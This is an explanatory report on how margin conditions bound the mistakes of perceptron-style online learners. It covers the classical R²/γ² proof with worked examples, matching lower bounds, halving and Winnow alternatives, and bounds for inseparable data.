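# Margin guarantees for perceptron-style online learners: how they bound the number of mistakes

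## What is a perceptron, and what does it mean to bound its mistakes?

A perceptron is an algorithm that learns to sort inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers. The algorithm multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the results and assigns the class by the sign of the sum. Examples arrive one at a time, and the algorithm changes its weights only after a wrong answer. Rosenblatt introduced the idea in *The Perceptron* (1958) as a model of how a brain might store and recognise patterns, but in machine learning the name now usually means the algorithm alone. If some linear rule separates the two classes with a gap between them, there is a limit to how many mistakes the perceptron can make, and that limit doesn't depend on how many examples arrive or how many numbers describe each one.

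### Learning in rounds

The guarantee belongs to online learning, where there is no training period before the learner has to perform. Every round t = 1, 2, 3, … runs the same way:

1. An input x_t arrives, a vector of d numbers called features.
2. The learner predicts its label, +1 or −1.
3. The learner sees the true label y_t. If the two differ, it has made a mistake.
4. The learner may change its rule before the next round.

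Dekel and White (2012), in *Introduction and Mistake Bound Analysis*, use a daily snow forecast as their example. The features are measurements such as the day's temperature and humidity, and the label is whether it snows. They make no assumption about where the sequence of examples comes from. The examples may drift or depend on one another, and an adversary may even choose them, whereas much of learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

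Without a distribution, nothing guarantees that new data will resemble old data, so error rate on new data, the usual measure, is not meaningful here. There is also no separate test set, because every prediction counts from the first round. The total number of mistakes, however, is meaningful for any sequence. A mistake bound is an upper limit on that total, valid for every sequence that meets stated conditions. If the limit is 50, a learner that runs for a million rounds errs on at most 0.005 percent of them, and a learner that runs forever eventually stops making mistakes. The limit doesn't determine when the last mistake happens, because an adversary can send easy inputs for a million rounds and then a hard one.

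Bounding the number of mistakes requires some condition on the data, because an opponent who could see each prediction and then declare the opposite label would make the learner wrong every time. The simplest condition is that the true labels follow one rule from a known finite list. Under this condition, Dekel and White bound the mistakes of their "halving algorithm", which predicts by majority vote among all the rules that have been right so far. Whenever the majority errs, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so a list of N rules allows at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a list of a million. This bound doesn't help with linear rules, because there are infinitely many of them. The perceptron's bound depends instead on the width of the gap between the classes.

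### Scores, distances and the margin

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w. Its score on an input x is the dot product

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and it predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The inputs with score zero form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that passes through the origin at right angles to w. Multiplying the score by the true label gives a convenient test of correctness: y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

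Dividing the score w·x by ‖w‖, the length of w, gives the signed distance from x to the hyperplane, which is positive on the side to which w points. For example, w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the point x = (2, 1) has a score of 10 and a distance of 2. Changing w to (30, 40) raises the score to 100 but leaves the hyperplane and the distance unchanged. A large score can therefore mean that x is far from the hyperplane or only that the weights are large. Novikoff (1963) similarly noted in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* that, for a finite set of examples, requiring every score to exceed some positive threshold is no stronger than requiring every score to exceed zero, because weights that meet the second requirement can be scaled up to meet the first.

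Two numbers describe how hard a sequence is.

The radius R is the length of the longest input vector.

A sequence is linearly separable if some fixed vector v classifies every example correctly, that is, if y_t(v·x_t) > 0 for all t. The distance from v's hyperplane to the nearest input is then the smallest value of y_t(v·x_t)/‖v‖ over the sequence. Unless stated otherwise, the margin γ is the largest such distance that any separator achieves. The separator that achieves it is called the maximum-margin classifier, and its hyperplane runs down the middle of an empty strip of width 2γ between the classes.

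If the data are separable and contain finitely many distinct inputs, γ is positive, because the smallest of finitely many positive distances is positive. In an infinite sequence, the inputs can get arbitrarily close to the boundary, so a positive margin is an additional assumption about the data.

The ratio of the margin γ to the radius R matters more than either number alone. Measuring every feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both by 100 without changing the problem. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) accordingly states the classical result in terms of a "normalized margin", the margin divided by the radius. This ratio cannot exceed 1, because no input is farther from a hyperplane through the origin than from the origin itself. The classical bound is R²/γ² mistakes, so if the margin is one tenth of the radius, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes.

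### The update

The perceptron starts with w = 0. After a correct prediction it leaves w alone. After a mistake on an input x with true label y, it replaces w by

w + yx.

In other words, it adds the input if the right answer was +1 and subtracts it if the right answer was −1.

A two-dimensional example shows why this update turns the hyperplane the right way. Suppose w is the arrow (1, 0), which points right. The boundary is the vertical line through the origin, and everything to the right of it gets +1. An input at (−1, 2) with true label +1 has a score of −1, so the perceptron gets it wrong and adds it to w. The new w is (0, 2), which points straight up. The boundary is now horizontal, and the input is on the positive side with a score of 4. When the perceptron wrongly predicts +1 for an input labelled −1, it subtracts the input, which turns the arrow away from it.

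The arithmetic behind the picture is one line. Since y² = 1,

y(w + yx)·x = y(w·x) + ‖x‖²,

so each update raises the signed score of the offending example by the square of its length, 5 in this case. That may not be enough. Had the arrow been ten times as long, (10, 0), the update would have given (9, 2) and a score of −5, still wrong: long weight vectors turn slowly. An update can also spoil examples that were right before. The input (2, −1), also with label +1, had a score of 2 under the old arrow and has −2 under the new one. From the rule alone, then, it is far from obvious that the process ever settles down.

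Some versions add ηyx for a fixed step size η > 0. If the perceptron starts at zero, the step size doesn't change its mistakes, because it multiplies every weight vector by η and leaves every sign the same.

The definition of a mistake has to cover a score of exactly zero, because the first score is always zero. Rosenblatt (1962) let the output be zero or indeterminate, Novikoff described the machine as having "refrained from commitment", and Dekel and White have it predict +1. This report counts a zero score as a mistake whatever the label, so a mistake means y(w·x) ≤ 0. If zeros counted as correct, a learner that starts at w = 0 would never update and, by definition, never make a mistake. Dekel and White's choice doesn't affect the bound, because their perceptron also updates only when y(w·x) ≤ 0, which is all the proof needs.

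### Hyperplanes that miss the origin

So far every boundary has passed through the origin, which is often the wrong place. Suppose there is one feature, and the value 1 has label −1 while the value 2 has label +1. A boundary at 1.5 separates them, but a boundary at 0 leaves both on the same side. Adding a constant b, called an offset, to the score fixes this. The rule becomes the sign of w·x + b, and the hyperplane can lie anywhere.

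The perceptron can learn b like any other weight if every input is given an extra feature that always equals 1, as *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, explains. The weight on that feature is b. The two inputs above become (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the weights (2, −3) separate them because 2x − 3 changes sign at x = 1.5.

If the two examples alternate, starting with (1, 1), the perceptron reaches exactly these weights. Starting from zero, its first four updates give (−1, −1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, 0), so the boundary swings back and forth before it settles. It makes 13 mistakes in total, four of them on scores of exactly zero.

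Thirteen mistakes is a lot for two points, partly because of the extra coordinate. The learner's task looks the same, but the margin γ and the radius R both change. On the original line, the cut at 1.5 is half a unit from each point. In the enlarged space, the length of the weight vector includes b, so the distance becomes (2x − 3)/√13 instead of (2x − 3)/2, up to sign, and the margin falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The radius grows from 2 to √5, about 2.24. The limit R²/γ² is therefore 65, well above the actual 13. Applying a bound for hyperplanes through the origin to a rule with an offset requires the R and γ of the enlarged inputs.

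Some data cannot be separated by a line, even with an offset. The standard example is "exclusive or", in which the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) have label −1, and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) have label +1. The scores w·x + b sum to 2b for each pair. If a line separated the labels, the first pair's sum would be negative and the second pair's positive, so no such line exists. According to the Notre Dame notes, the result comes from Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on perceptrons and helped to bring on the first "AI winter", the slump in the field during the 1970s.

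### Where the algorithm and the theorem came from

The perceptron of 1958 was much more elaborate than the rule above. Rosenblatt, then at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described a "retina" of sensory units wired largely at random to a layer of association units, which drove the responses. The modern input vector corresponds to the activity of the association units, and the modern weights to the strengths of their connections to a response. Learning also worked differently. In the paper's main analysis, the experimenter "forced" the desired response during training, and Rosenblatt then calculated the probability of a correct response later. He also considered a variant that rewarded right answers and punished wrong ones.

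In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt described the rule of changing the weights only after an error, which he called error correction. He gave as a reason to prefer it that procedures that reinforce by the same amount whether or not the response was correct cannot in general be relied on to reach a solution, even where one exists. Error correction always reaches a solution in finite time, provided that one exists and every stimulus keeps recurring. Rosenblatt conceded in a footnote that the original proof of this was not rigorous and credited later versions to Block, Joseph, Kesten and others. The book's bound on the number of corrections includes the number of different stimuli as a factor, and Rosenblatt thought it a poor estimate of the actual number.

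H. D. Block's paper on the perceptron as a model of brain function appeared in January 1962. Albert Novikoff presented a proof at a symposium in Brooklyn that April and issued it as a report the following January. By then, Novikoff wrote, the theorem was among the most often re-proved in the field, and some early statements had been unclear enough that "reasonable men" doubted it. His version considers a finite set of examples, each repeated infinitely often, and states that the perceptron makes only finitely many corrections, whatever its starting weights. The statement does not include the formula R²/γ², but the two inequalities in the proof yield it.

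Sources therefore differ on whom they credit for the explicit bound. Mohri and Rostamizadeh credit Novikoff alone, while Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, also credit Block. Freund and Schapire consider the bound significant because it does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, which gave them reason to expect the perceptron to do well on data with very many features.

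## Why does a margin limit the number of mistakes, and can any learner do better?

After each mistake, the perceptron adds the misclassified input to its weight vector w or subtracts it, depending on the input's label. This increases w's component in the direction of a correct rule by at least a fixed amount, the margin. The length of w also grows, but more slowly, because each input was on the wrong side of w's boundary when it was added or subtracted. A vector's component in any direction can't exceed its length, so the mistakes have to stop. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than this bound allows if the inputs have enough dimensions, but some learners do far better when there are few dimensions or few relevant features.

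### The theorem and its proof

Suppose every input has length at most R and, for some γ > 0, there is a unit vector v that satisfies y_t(v·x_t) ≥ γ in every round. Then a perceptron that starts at w = 0 makes at most R²/γ² mistakes.

The vector v is a comparator, a fixed rule that appears only in the analysis. Ng (2003) proves the theorem in three steps in *CS229 Lecture notes*.

1. Each mistake raises w·v by at least γ. A mistake on x with label y turns w·v into (w + yx)·v = w·v + y(v·x), and by assumption the last term is at least γ. After M mistakes, w·v ≥ Mγ.
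2. Each mistake raises the squared length of w by at most R². The new squared length is ‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because a mistake means y(w·x) ≤ 0, and the last term is at most R². After M mistakes, ‖w‖² ≤ MR².
3. The two collide. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Since v has length 1, w·v ≤ ‖w‖, and therefore Mγ ≤ w·v ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M·R. Dividing by √M·γ and squaring gives M ≤ R²/γ².

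Step 2 depends on updating only after mistakes. If the perceptron also added inputs that it had classified correctly, the middle term could be positive. The length of w could then grow as fast as its component along the separating direction, and the proof would no longer limit the number of mistakes.

The same inequalities limit the angle between w and v. Its cosine is w·v/‖w‖, which is at least √M·γ/R after M mistakes. When the perceptron has made a quarter of the R²/γ² mistakes that the bound allows, the cosine is therefore at least one half, and the angle is at most 60 degrees. If the perceptron reaches the bound, w points exactly in the direction of v.

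Take two inputs in the plane, A = (1, 3) with label +1 and B = (−1, 2) with label −1, and let them alternate, starting with A. The best separator is v = (1, 0), which simply reads off the sign of the first feature. Both inputs are at distance 1 from its boundary, so γ = 1. The longer input is A, with squared length 10, so R² = 10 and the theorem allows 10 mistakes. The perceptron makes five:

| Mistake | Input | w afterwards | w·v | Least possible w·v (Mγ) | ‖w‖² | Greatest possible ‖w‖² (MR²) |
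|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | B | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | B | (3, −1) | 3 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | A | (4, 2) | 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | B | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The perceptron classifies A correctly once between the second and third mistakes, so B appears twice in a row. The score is exactly zero at each of the last three mistakes. After the fifth mistake, w = (5, 0) classifies both inputs correctly, so it never changes again.

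The reach w·v grows at the slowest rate the proof permits, but the length of w stays well below its ceiling. This is partly because B has a squared length of only 5, and partly because B had a score of 5 on the wrong side at the second mistake, so subtracting it made w shorter. The length would equal its ceiling only if every mistake fell on an input of maximum length with a score of exactly zero.

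In *Proof of the Perceptron Mistake Lemma*, Kakade derives the same limit by tracking the squared distance from w to a stretched copy of the comparator. Kakade scales the inputs to length at most 1. For general R, the copy is w* = (R²/γ)v. A mistake changes ‖w − w*‖² by 2y(w·x) − 2y(w*·x) + ‖x‖². The first term is at most zero, the second at most −2R² and the third at most R², so each mistake reduces the squared distance by at least R². The squared distance starts at R⁴/γ² and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most R²/γ² mistakes. In the example, w* = (10, 0), and the squared distance falls from 100 to 90, 65, 50, 40 and 25. The weights stop halfway to w* because the perceptron updates only on mistakes, and by then it classifies both inputs correctly.

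### What the bound does not depend on

The formula R²/γ² contains neither the number of features nor the number of rounds nor the step size.

The mistake bound is independent of the dimension only if R and γ don't change as features are added. If each of d features can be 0 or 1, an input can be as long as √d, so the bound can depend on d through the radius R. The theorem is still useful when input lengths are kept in check. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026), which concerns functions that shallow logic circuits compute, runs a perceptron over a large set of derived features and relies on a bound that doesn't grow with their number.

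The theorem also holds for any other separator. In the example, the direction (3, 1) separates A from B too, but B is only 0.32 from its boundary, so the theorem allows up to 100 mistakes. Both limits apply to the same run, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the smaller one. Mohri and Rostamizadeh state such bounds in terms of any linear separator, "including the best". The perceptron never uses v or γ, so it benefits from a wide margin without anyone having to find the best separator or adjust a setting to suit the margin. However, someone who doesn't know γ knows only that the mistakes will end, not how many are left.

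Starting from nonzero weights changes the limit but keeps it finite. Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, give a version of the limit for any starting vector w₀, which replaces R² with R² − 2μ, where μ is the smallest value of y(w₀·x) over the training examples. If w₀ gets some example badly wrong, μ is very negative and the limit is large.

Murphy and colleagues also had a computer check the proof. They wrote the perceptron in Coq, a language in which a program can come with a formal proof that the computer verifies step by step. Their perceptron passes through a finite training set repeatedly until it completes a pass without error. The theorem states that, for every separable training set and every starting vector, the program stops after a finite number of passes, and that whenever it stops, its weights classify the whole set correctly. The second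 part follows almost immediately from the program's definition. To prove the first, Murphy and colleagues had to make the program record which examples it misclassified, prove the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and show that the record cannot grow longer than the two growth rates allow.

The proof uses no axioms beyond Coq's own logic, and it computes an explicit limit on the number of iterations if a separator is known. It treats a score of zero as an error and works with rational numbers, so there are no rounding errors. It covers a single perceptron and a finite set of inputs, not an arbitrary stream, and the program cannot determine whether its data are separable.

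The argument extends to other prediction problems with small changes. With more than two classes, a common perceptron keeps one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. After a mistake, it adds the input to the correct class's vector and subtracts it from the predicted class's vector. Because each mistake changes two vectors, their combined squared length can grow by 2R² instead of R². The limit becomes 2R²/γ², which *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) gives for separable data. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) applies the idea to a learner that watches someone's decisions and infers what that person is trying to maximise. Standard methods for this problem update in every round. Under a margin condition, skipping the update in rounds without a mistake gives guarantees that don't depend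 on the number of rounds.

### No learner does better in high dimension

If R²/γ² is a whole number m and the inputs have at least m dimensions, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make m mistakes, no matter how much computation the learner uses.

The adversary uses m inputs of length R, all at right angles to one another. The simplest choice is x_i = Re_i, where e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. It presents them one at a time and declares each label to be the opposite of the learner's prediction, so the learner is wrong m times in a row. The labels still have to satisfy the theorem's condition, and they do, whatever they turned out to be. Let

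v = (y₁e₁ + y₂e₂ + … + y_m e_m)/√m.

This vector has length 1, and y_i(v·x_i) = R/√m = γ for every i. (If R²/γ² is not a whole number, the adversary rounds it down and the margin is a little wider than γ.)

With a margin of one tenth of the radius, the adversary can force 100 mistakes with 100 inputs, which is exactly the perceptron's limit. The adversary hardly has to adapt to the perceptron, whose score is always zero because each new input is at right angles to all earlier ones. Predicting at random doesn't help much. If the labels come from coin tosses, any learner gets half of them wrong on average, and a separator with margin γ exists for every outcome of the tosses.

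The construction works because linear rules with margin γ can label these m inputs in every possible way. Learning theorists say that the rules shatter such a set, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set it shatters. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, proved that for any class of rules an adversary can force at least as many mistakes as the VC dimension. The perceptron's theorem therefore has a consequence outside online learning, which is that linear rules with margin γ cannot shatter a set of more than R²/γ² inputs.

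This argument needs at least m dimensions, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d non-zero vectors at right angles to one another. In the example with A and B, R²/γ² is 10, but the plane has only two perpendicular directions, so this adversary can force only two mistakes. In general, the argument proves a lower bound of about R²/γ² or d, whichever is smaller. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, still cite it in that form as the well-known lower bound for online linear classification. It rules out any general improvement on R²/γ² when d is large, but leaves a wide gap between the lower bound and R²/γ² when d is small.

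### Few dimensions: learners that stay in the middle

In the plane, a linear rule through the origin is just a direction, a point on a circle. Every labelled input rules out half the circle, and the rules that survive all inputs so far form an arc. Consider a learner that always predicts with the middle of that arc. Whenever it errs, the correct rules lie on the other side of the middle, so at least half of the arc drops out. The arc cannot shrink to nothing, because every direction within an angle of arcsin(γ/R) of v also classifies all the inputs correctly. The full circle measures 2π and the arc never measures less than 2 arcsin(γ/R), so the learner makes at most

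log₂(π / arcsin(γ/R))

mistakes. For A and B this comes to 3. The learner in fact makes at most two, one on A if its first guess is wrong and one on B. An arc of 45 degrees is then left, and its middle gets both inputs right. The perceptron needed five mistakes.

No deterministic learner in the plane can guarantee fewer mistakes. The adversary can choose each input so that its boundary cuts the surviving arc in half, then declare the label that the learner didn't predict. Some margin is therefore necessary, because without one the adversary could keep halving the arc forever. Daniely and colleagues note that the adversary can do this even with a single input feature, if the rule may have an offset.

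The perceptron's larger bound in the plane reflects mistakes it can actually make. An adversary can keep presenting inputs of length R at right angles to w, with labels that push w back towards v. After k mistakes w has length √k·R, so the next input turns it by about 1/√k radians, past v, and the one after that turns it back. With a suitable first input, the angle between w and v stays near half a swing, about 1/(2√k), so the inputs stay about R/(2√k) away from v's boundary. The adversary can therefore force about R²/(4γ²) mistakes while keeping a margin of γ. If γ is a tenth of R, that is about 25 mistakes, whereas choosing the middle of the arc guarantees at most 4.

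In d dimensions the arc becomes a region. Let the learner run the halving algorithm on all weight vectors of length at most 1, with the majority measured by volume instead of a count. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining volume. A small ball around a shortened copy of v always survives, and its radius is γ/(R + γ), so the surviving fraction of the volume is never below (γ/(R + γ))^d. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

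d·log₂(1 + R/γ).

This is close to the best possible. An adversary can divide the d dimensions into d/2 separate planes and play the arc-halving game in each. Sharing one unit vector v among the planes shrinks the margin in each by a factor of √(d/2), but this only slightly reduces the number of mistakes the adversary can force, because the factor appears inside a logarithm. The table compares the number of mistakes that this adversary, or the one with perpendicular inputs, forces on every deterministic learner with the two learners' guarantees.

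| Dimensions d | R/γ | Forced on every learner | Vote by volume, at most | Perceptron, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 34 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 3,459 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 13 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 35 | 66 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 6,658 | 10,000 |

When R/γ = 10, the perceptron has the better guarantee in 29 or more dimensions. When R/γ = 100, it needs about 1,500 dimensions to have the better guarantee. Narrow margins favour the vote because making the margin ten times narrower multiplies the perceptron's mistake limit by 100 but adds only about 3.3 mistakes per dimension to the vote's limit.

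The vote takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to remember every constraint and compare volumes. A single central rule is nearly as good. Any hyperplane through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 percent, on each side. A learner that predicts with the centre of gravity therefore discards at least that share of the remaining volume with each mistake, and its mistake limit is about one and a half times the vote's. In *Bayes and Tukey Meet at the Center Point*, Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2004) studied several definitions of the centre and found that they almost coincide for linear rules. They guarantee that, on randomly drawn data, the central rule's error rate is at most about 1.71 times that of the full vote. This guarantee does not cover mistakes on arbitrary sequences.

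Faster methods exist. According to *Margin-Independent Online Multiclass Learning via Convex Geometry* (Guruganesh, Liu and colleagues, 2021), linear programming can implement halving-type learners efficiently, with on the order of d·log(1/γ) mistakes for inputs of length at most 1. The paper's own algorithm has a slightly worse bound, of order d·log(d/γ). In the proof, each mistake removes a quarter of a slightly inflated version of the surviving region. With d = 10 and γ = 0.01, the proof's constants give a bound of about 320 mistakes, compared with 66 for the vote and 10,000 for the perceptron.

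In exchange, that algorithm can handle inputs very close to the boundary. A single such input makes γ tiny for the whole sequence, which makes the perceptron's mistake bound very large. Guruganesh and colleagues weight each mistake by the input's distance from the true boundary, and show that the weighted total is at most of order d·log d, regardless of the number of rounds or the margin. The number of mistakes at distance γ or more is therefore at most of order (d·log d)/γ, even if other inputs come much closer. They could not find a useful guarantee of this kind for the perceptron or for halving.

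The quantity d·log(1/γ) also appears when no rule is perfect. For that case, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) shows that a learner can make at most on the order of √(T·d·log(1/γ)) more mistakes over T rounds than the best rule with margin γ.

### Few relevant features: Winnow

High dimension is harmless in another situation, when almost all the features are irrelevant. Suppose each input consists of n features that are 0 or 1, and the label is positive exactly when at least one of k particular features is 1. The learner doesn't know which k. Littlestone's algorithm Winnow starts with every weight at 1 and predicts positive when the weights of the active features (those equal to 1) add up to more than n/2. It changes the weights only after a mistake, and it multiplies where the perceptron adds:

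- If it wrongly predicted negative, it doubles the weights of the active features.
- If it wrongly predicted positive, it sets the weights of the active features to zero.

Littlestone proved that this algorithm makes at most 2k·log₂ n + 2 mistakes. A doubling happens only when the true label is positive, so at least one relevant feature is active and its weight doubles. Relevant weights never drop to zero, because no relevant feature is active when the true label is negative. The algorithm doubles a weight only while it is at most n/2, so no weight exceeds n. Each relevant weight can therefore double at most log₂ n times, and there are at most k·log₂ n doublings. The total weight, which starts at n, limits the other kind of mistake, a zeroing. A doubling adds at most n/2 to the total and a zeroing removes more than n/2, so zeroings can outnumber doublings by at most two.

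Littlestone also showed that, for any deterministic learner, some sequence of examples in this task causes at least k·⌊log₂(n/k)⌋ mistakes, so Winnow's mistake bound is within a modest factor of the best possible.

The perceptron does much worse. *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1995) describes an adversary that forces it to make n − k + 1 mistakes whenever that number is a power of two. The adversary uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. It turns each row into two candidate inputs, one with the −1s replaced by 0s, and the other with the 0s and 1s swapped. From the second row on, the two candidates have equal dot products with each earlier input. The perceptron's weights are a combination of earlier inputs, so both candidates get the same score and the same prediction. Their true labels differ, so the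 adversary picks the one that the perceptron gets wrong.

The same adversary works against the perceptron and every other learner whose weights are the starting weights plus some combination of past inputs. This includes every linear learner whose predictions don't change when all the inputs are rotated. If the starting weights are not zero, the adversary still forces half as many mistakes. A learner that treats all directions alike cannot exploit the fact that the correct rule lies close to a few coordinate axes.

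Suppose only k = 3 of n = 1,026 features matter. With an extra feature to supply the offset, the rule "at least one of the three" has a margin of at least 1/√13, and the squared radius is 1,027.

| Learner | Mistakes with 1,026 features, 3 relevant |
|---|---|
| Any deterministic learner | can be forced to make 24 |
| Halving over all 179 million triples of features | at most 27 |
| Winnow | at most 62 |
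| Perceptron | at most 13,351; can be forced to make 1,024 |

Halving has a smaller mistake limit than Winnow but needs a list of every candidate rule, while Winnow stores 1,026 weights. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) cites Winnow for this reason. For a class of rules that split the vertices of a graph in two, it gives a bound of either order d + log n mistakes, in time that grows exponentially with a graph parameter d, or order d·log n mistakes, in polynomial time.

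Winnow's advantage also appears on random data. With 20 relevant features, Kivinen and Warmuth found that raising the total number of features from 200 to 400 hardly affected Winnow but greatly increased the perceptron's mistakes. However, the perceptron made fewer mistakes than Winnow when two fifths of all features were relevant and fewer than two were active in a typical input. Kivinen and Warmuth had tuned Winnow for the worst case with noise, and a different tuning would have guaranteed fewer mistakes on this noise-free data than the perceptron made.

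### Margins measured in other norms

The two algorithms' bounds measure length differently. The perceptron's bound uses Euclidean length for both the inputs and the comparator, so an input with many active features is long, even if most of them are irrelevant. Winnow-like bounds measure an input by its largest feature and a comparator by the sum of its absolute weights. An input with a thousand active features then has size 1, and a comparator with few non-zero weights is small.

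The p-norm perceptrons lie between the perceptron and Winnow. The p-norm of x is (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p), which is Euclidean length for p = 2 and approaches the largest absolute feature as p grows. After each mistake, the algorithm adds yx to a running total z, as the perceptron does, but it predicts with weights sign(z_i)|z_i|^(p−1). This is the perceptron when p = 2, and as p grows, the features with the largest totals in absolute value dominate the prediction. *General Convergence Results for Linear Discriminant Updates* (Grove, Littlestone and Schuurmans, 2001) gives a single convergence proof that covers the perceptron, Winnow and a broad family of related algorithms.

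The limit for a p-norm perceptron is

(p − 1)·X²/γ_p²,

where X is the largest p-norm of any input and γ_p is the p-norm margin, the quantity that Gentile, in *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm*, uses in a similar bound. To compute it, divide y(u·x) by the q-norm of the comparator u instead of its Euclidean length, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula is R²/γ² again. Setting p to twice the natural logarithm of the number of features makes X at most √e times the largest feature, and the number of features enters the bound only through its logarithm. In the example with 1,026 features this gives at most 1,714 mistakes, about an eighth of the perceptron's limit but far above Winnow's 62. The p-norm bound grows with k² here and Winnow's with k. Unlike the basic Winnow, though, a p-norm perceptron can learn negative weights without any change to its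 inputs.

Littlestone's second version of Winnow, which divides weights where the first sets them to zero, handles a wider range of linear rules, such as "at least r of these k features". Its multiplier depends on the width of the gap between the two classes, so the user has to know that width in advance. Its mistake limit grows with the inverse square of the gap, as the perceptron's does with the margin, and for some linear rules on 0/1 features the gap is exponentially small in n. Kivinen and Warmuth report a result by Maass and Turán that both the perceptron and Winnow can make exponentially many mistakes on arbitrary rules of this kind. A learner built on Vaidya's linear programming method makes at most on the order of n²·log n mistakes, but needs much more computation per update.

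### More than one layer

In a neural network, each unit, or neuron, in the first layer applies a linear rule to the input, and the next layer applies more linear rules to the first layer's outputs. Daniely and colleagues asked in 2025 whether margins also limit mistakes in networks whose units output only a sign. A margin in the first layer alone guarantees a finite limit, but that limit usually depends on the dimension d. It is determined by how many points fit into a ball of radius 1 if every pair must be separated by a hyperplane that stays at least γ away from all the points. For small γ, that number grows exponentially with d, and for some networks, every deterministic learner can be forced to make at least that many mistakes.

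If every unit in every layer has margin γ, the limit again does not depend on the dimension. It is of order log Y/γ^(4L+2), up to logarithmic factors, where Y is the number of possible labels and L is the depth of the network. The proof uses the perceptron's theorem to show that a small sample of the units in each layer can stand in for all of them. The exponent makes the guarantee weak for deep networks. At depth 2, halving the margin multiplies the limit by about 1,000, compared with 4 for a single perceptron. For this case, Daniely and colleagues give only the lower bound from linear rules, which is the smaller of 1/γ² and d. They leave open whether the limit has to grow exponentially with depth.

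## What does the bound say when no line separates the data?

If no linear rule classifies every example correctly, the perceptron can keep making mistakes forever, so no fixed number bounds them. A weaker guarantee limits the mistakes in terms of how far any chosen linear rule falls short of separating the data with a margin. This bound reduces to R²/γ² when some rule separates the data with margin γ. Another option is to give the learner richer features, in which a linear rule may separate the data.

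### Mistakes that never stop

The four "exclusive or" points, with a constant third feature to supply the offset, defeat the perceptron completely:

| Round | Input | Label | Score | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | (0, 0, −2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | +1 | −2 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1, 1) | +1 | −3 | (0, 0, 0) |

After four mistakes the weights are back at zero. If the points keep arriving in this order, the perceptron is wrong in every round, although a line can classify three of the four correctly.

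The same thing happens, usually less drastically, with any finite inseparable set whose examples keep coming back. A perceptron that stopped making mistakes would hold weights that classify the whole set correctly, and no such weights exist. Harks (2026) states in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* that a set is inseparable exactly when some weighted average of the vectors yx is zero. A zero average rules out a separator because a separator would have a positive dot product with each of these vectors, and therefore with every weighted average of them. For the four points above, the plain average is zero.

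On a finite inseparable set, the length of w never exceeds its starting value by more than a constant that depends only on the examples. This is Block and Levin's cycling theorem, which Harks extends. The updates therefore largely cancel one another, and their average shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. Harks's version covers learners that always correct the worst-scoring example, or one whose signed score is within a fixed tolerance of the worst. The limit on the length of w then grows at most linearly with the tolerance.

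### Measuring how far a rule falls short

Take any comparator u of length 1 and any target margin ρ > 0. The hinge loss of u on an example is

ℓ = max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/ρ).

The hinge loss is zero if x lies on the correct side of u's hyperplane at a distance of at least ρ. It is 1 if x lies on the hyperplane, and 1 + s/ρ if x lies at distance s on the wrong side, so it never exceeds 1 + R/ρ. *Linear Hinge Loss and Average Margin* proposed a loss of this kind as the key tool for understanding both the perceptron and Winnow.

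The target margin has to be positive. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* points out that if the loss only started to grow once an example was on the wrong side, a comparator could misclassify every example by a tiny margin and have almost no loss. With a positive target, each mistake the comparator makes adds at least 1 to its loss.

Let L₁ be the sum of u's hinge losses over the rounds in which the perceptron errs, and L₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. Mohri and Rostamizadeh survey two limits on the number of mistakes M, which hold for every u and every ρ:

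M ≤ (R/ρ + √L₁)²  and  M ≤ (R/ρ + L₂)².

*Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013) credits the first bound to Gentile (2003) and to Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2005). The second comes from Freund and Schapire. Summing the losses over all rounds gives larger bounds that still hold. If the data are separable, choosing the best separator and ρ = γ makes both losses zero, so both bounds become R²/γ².

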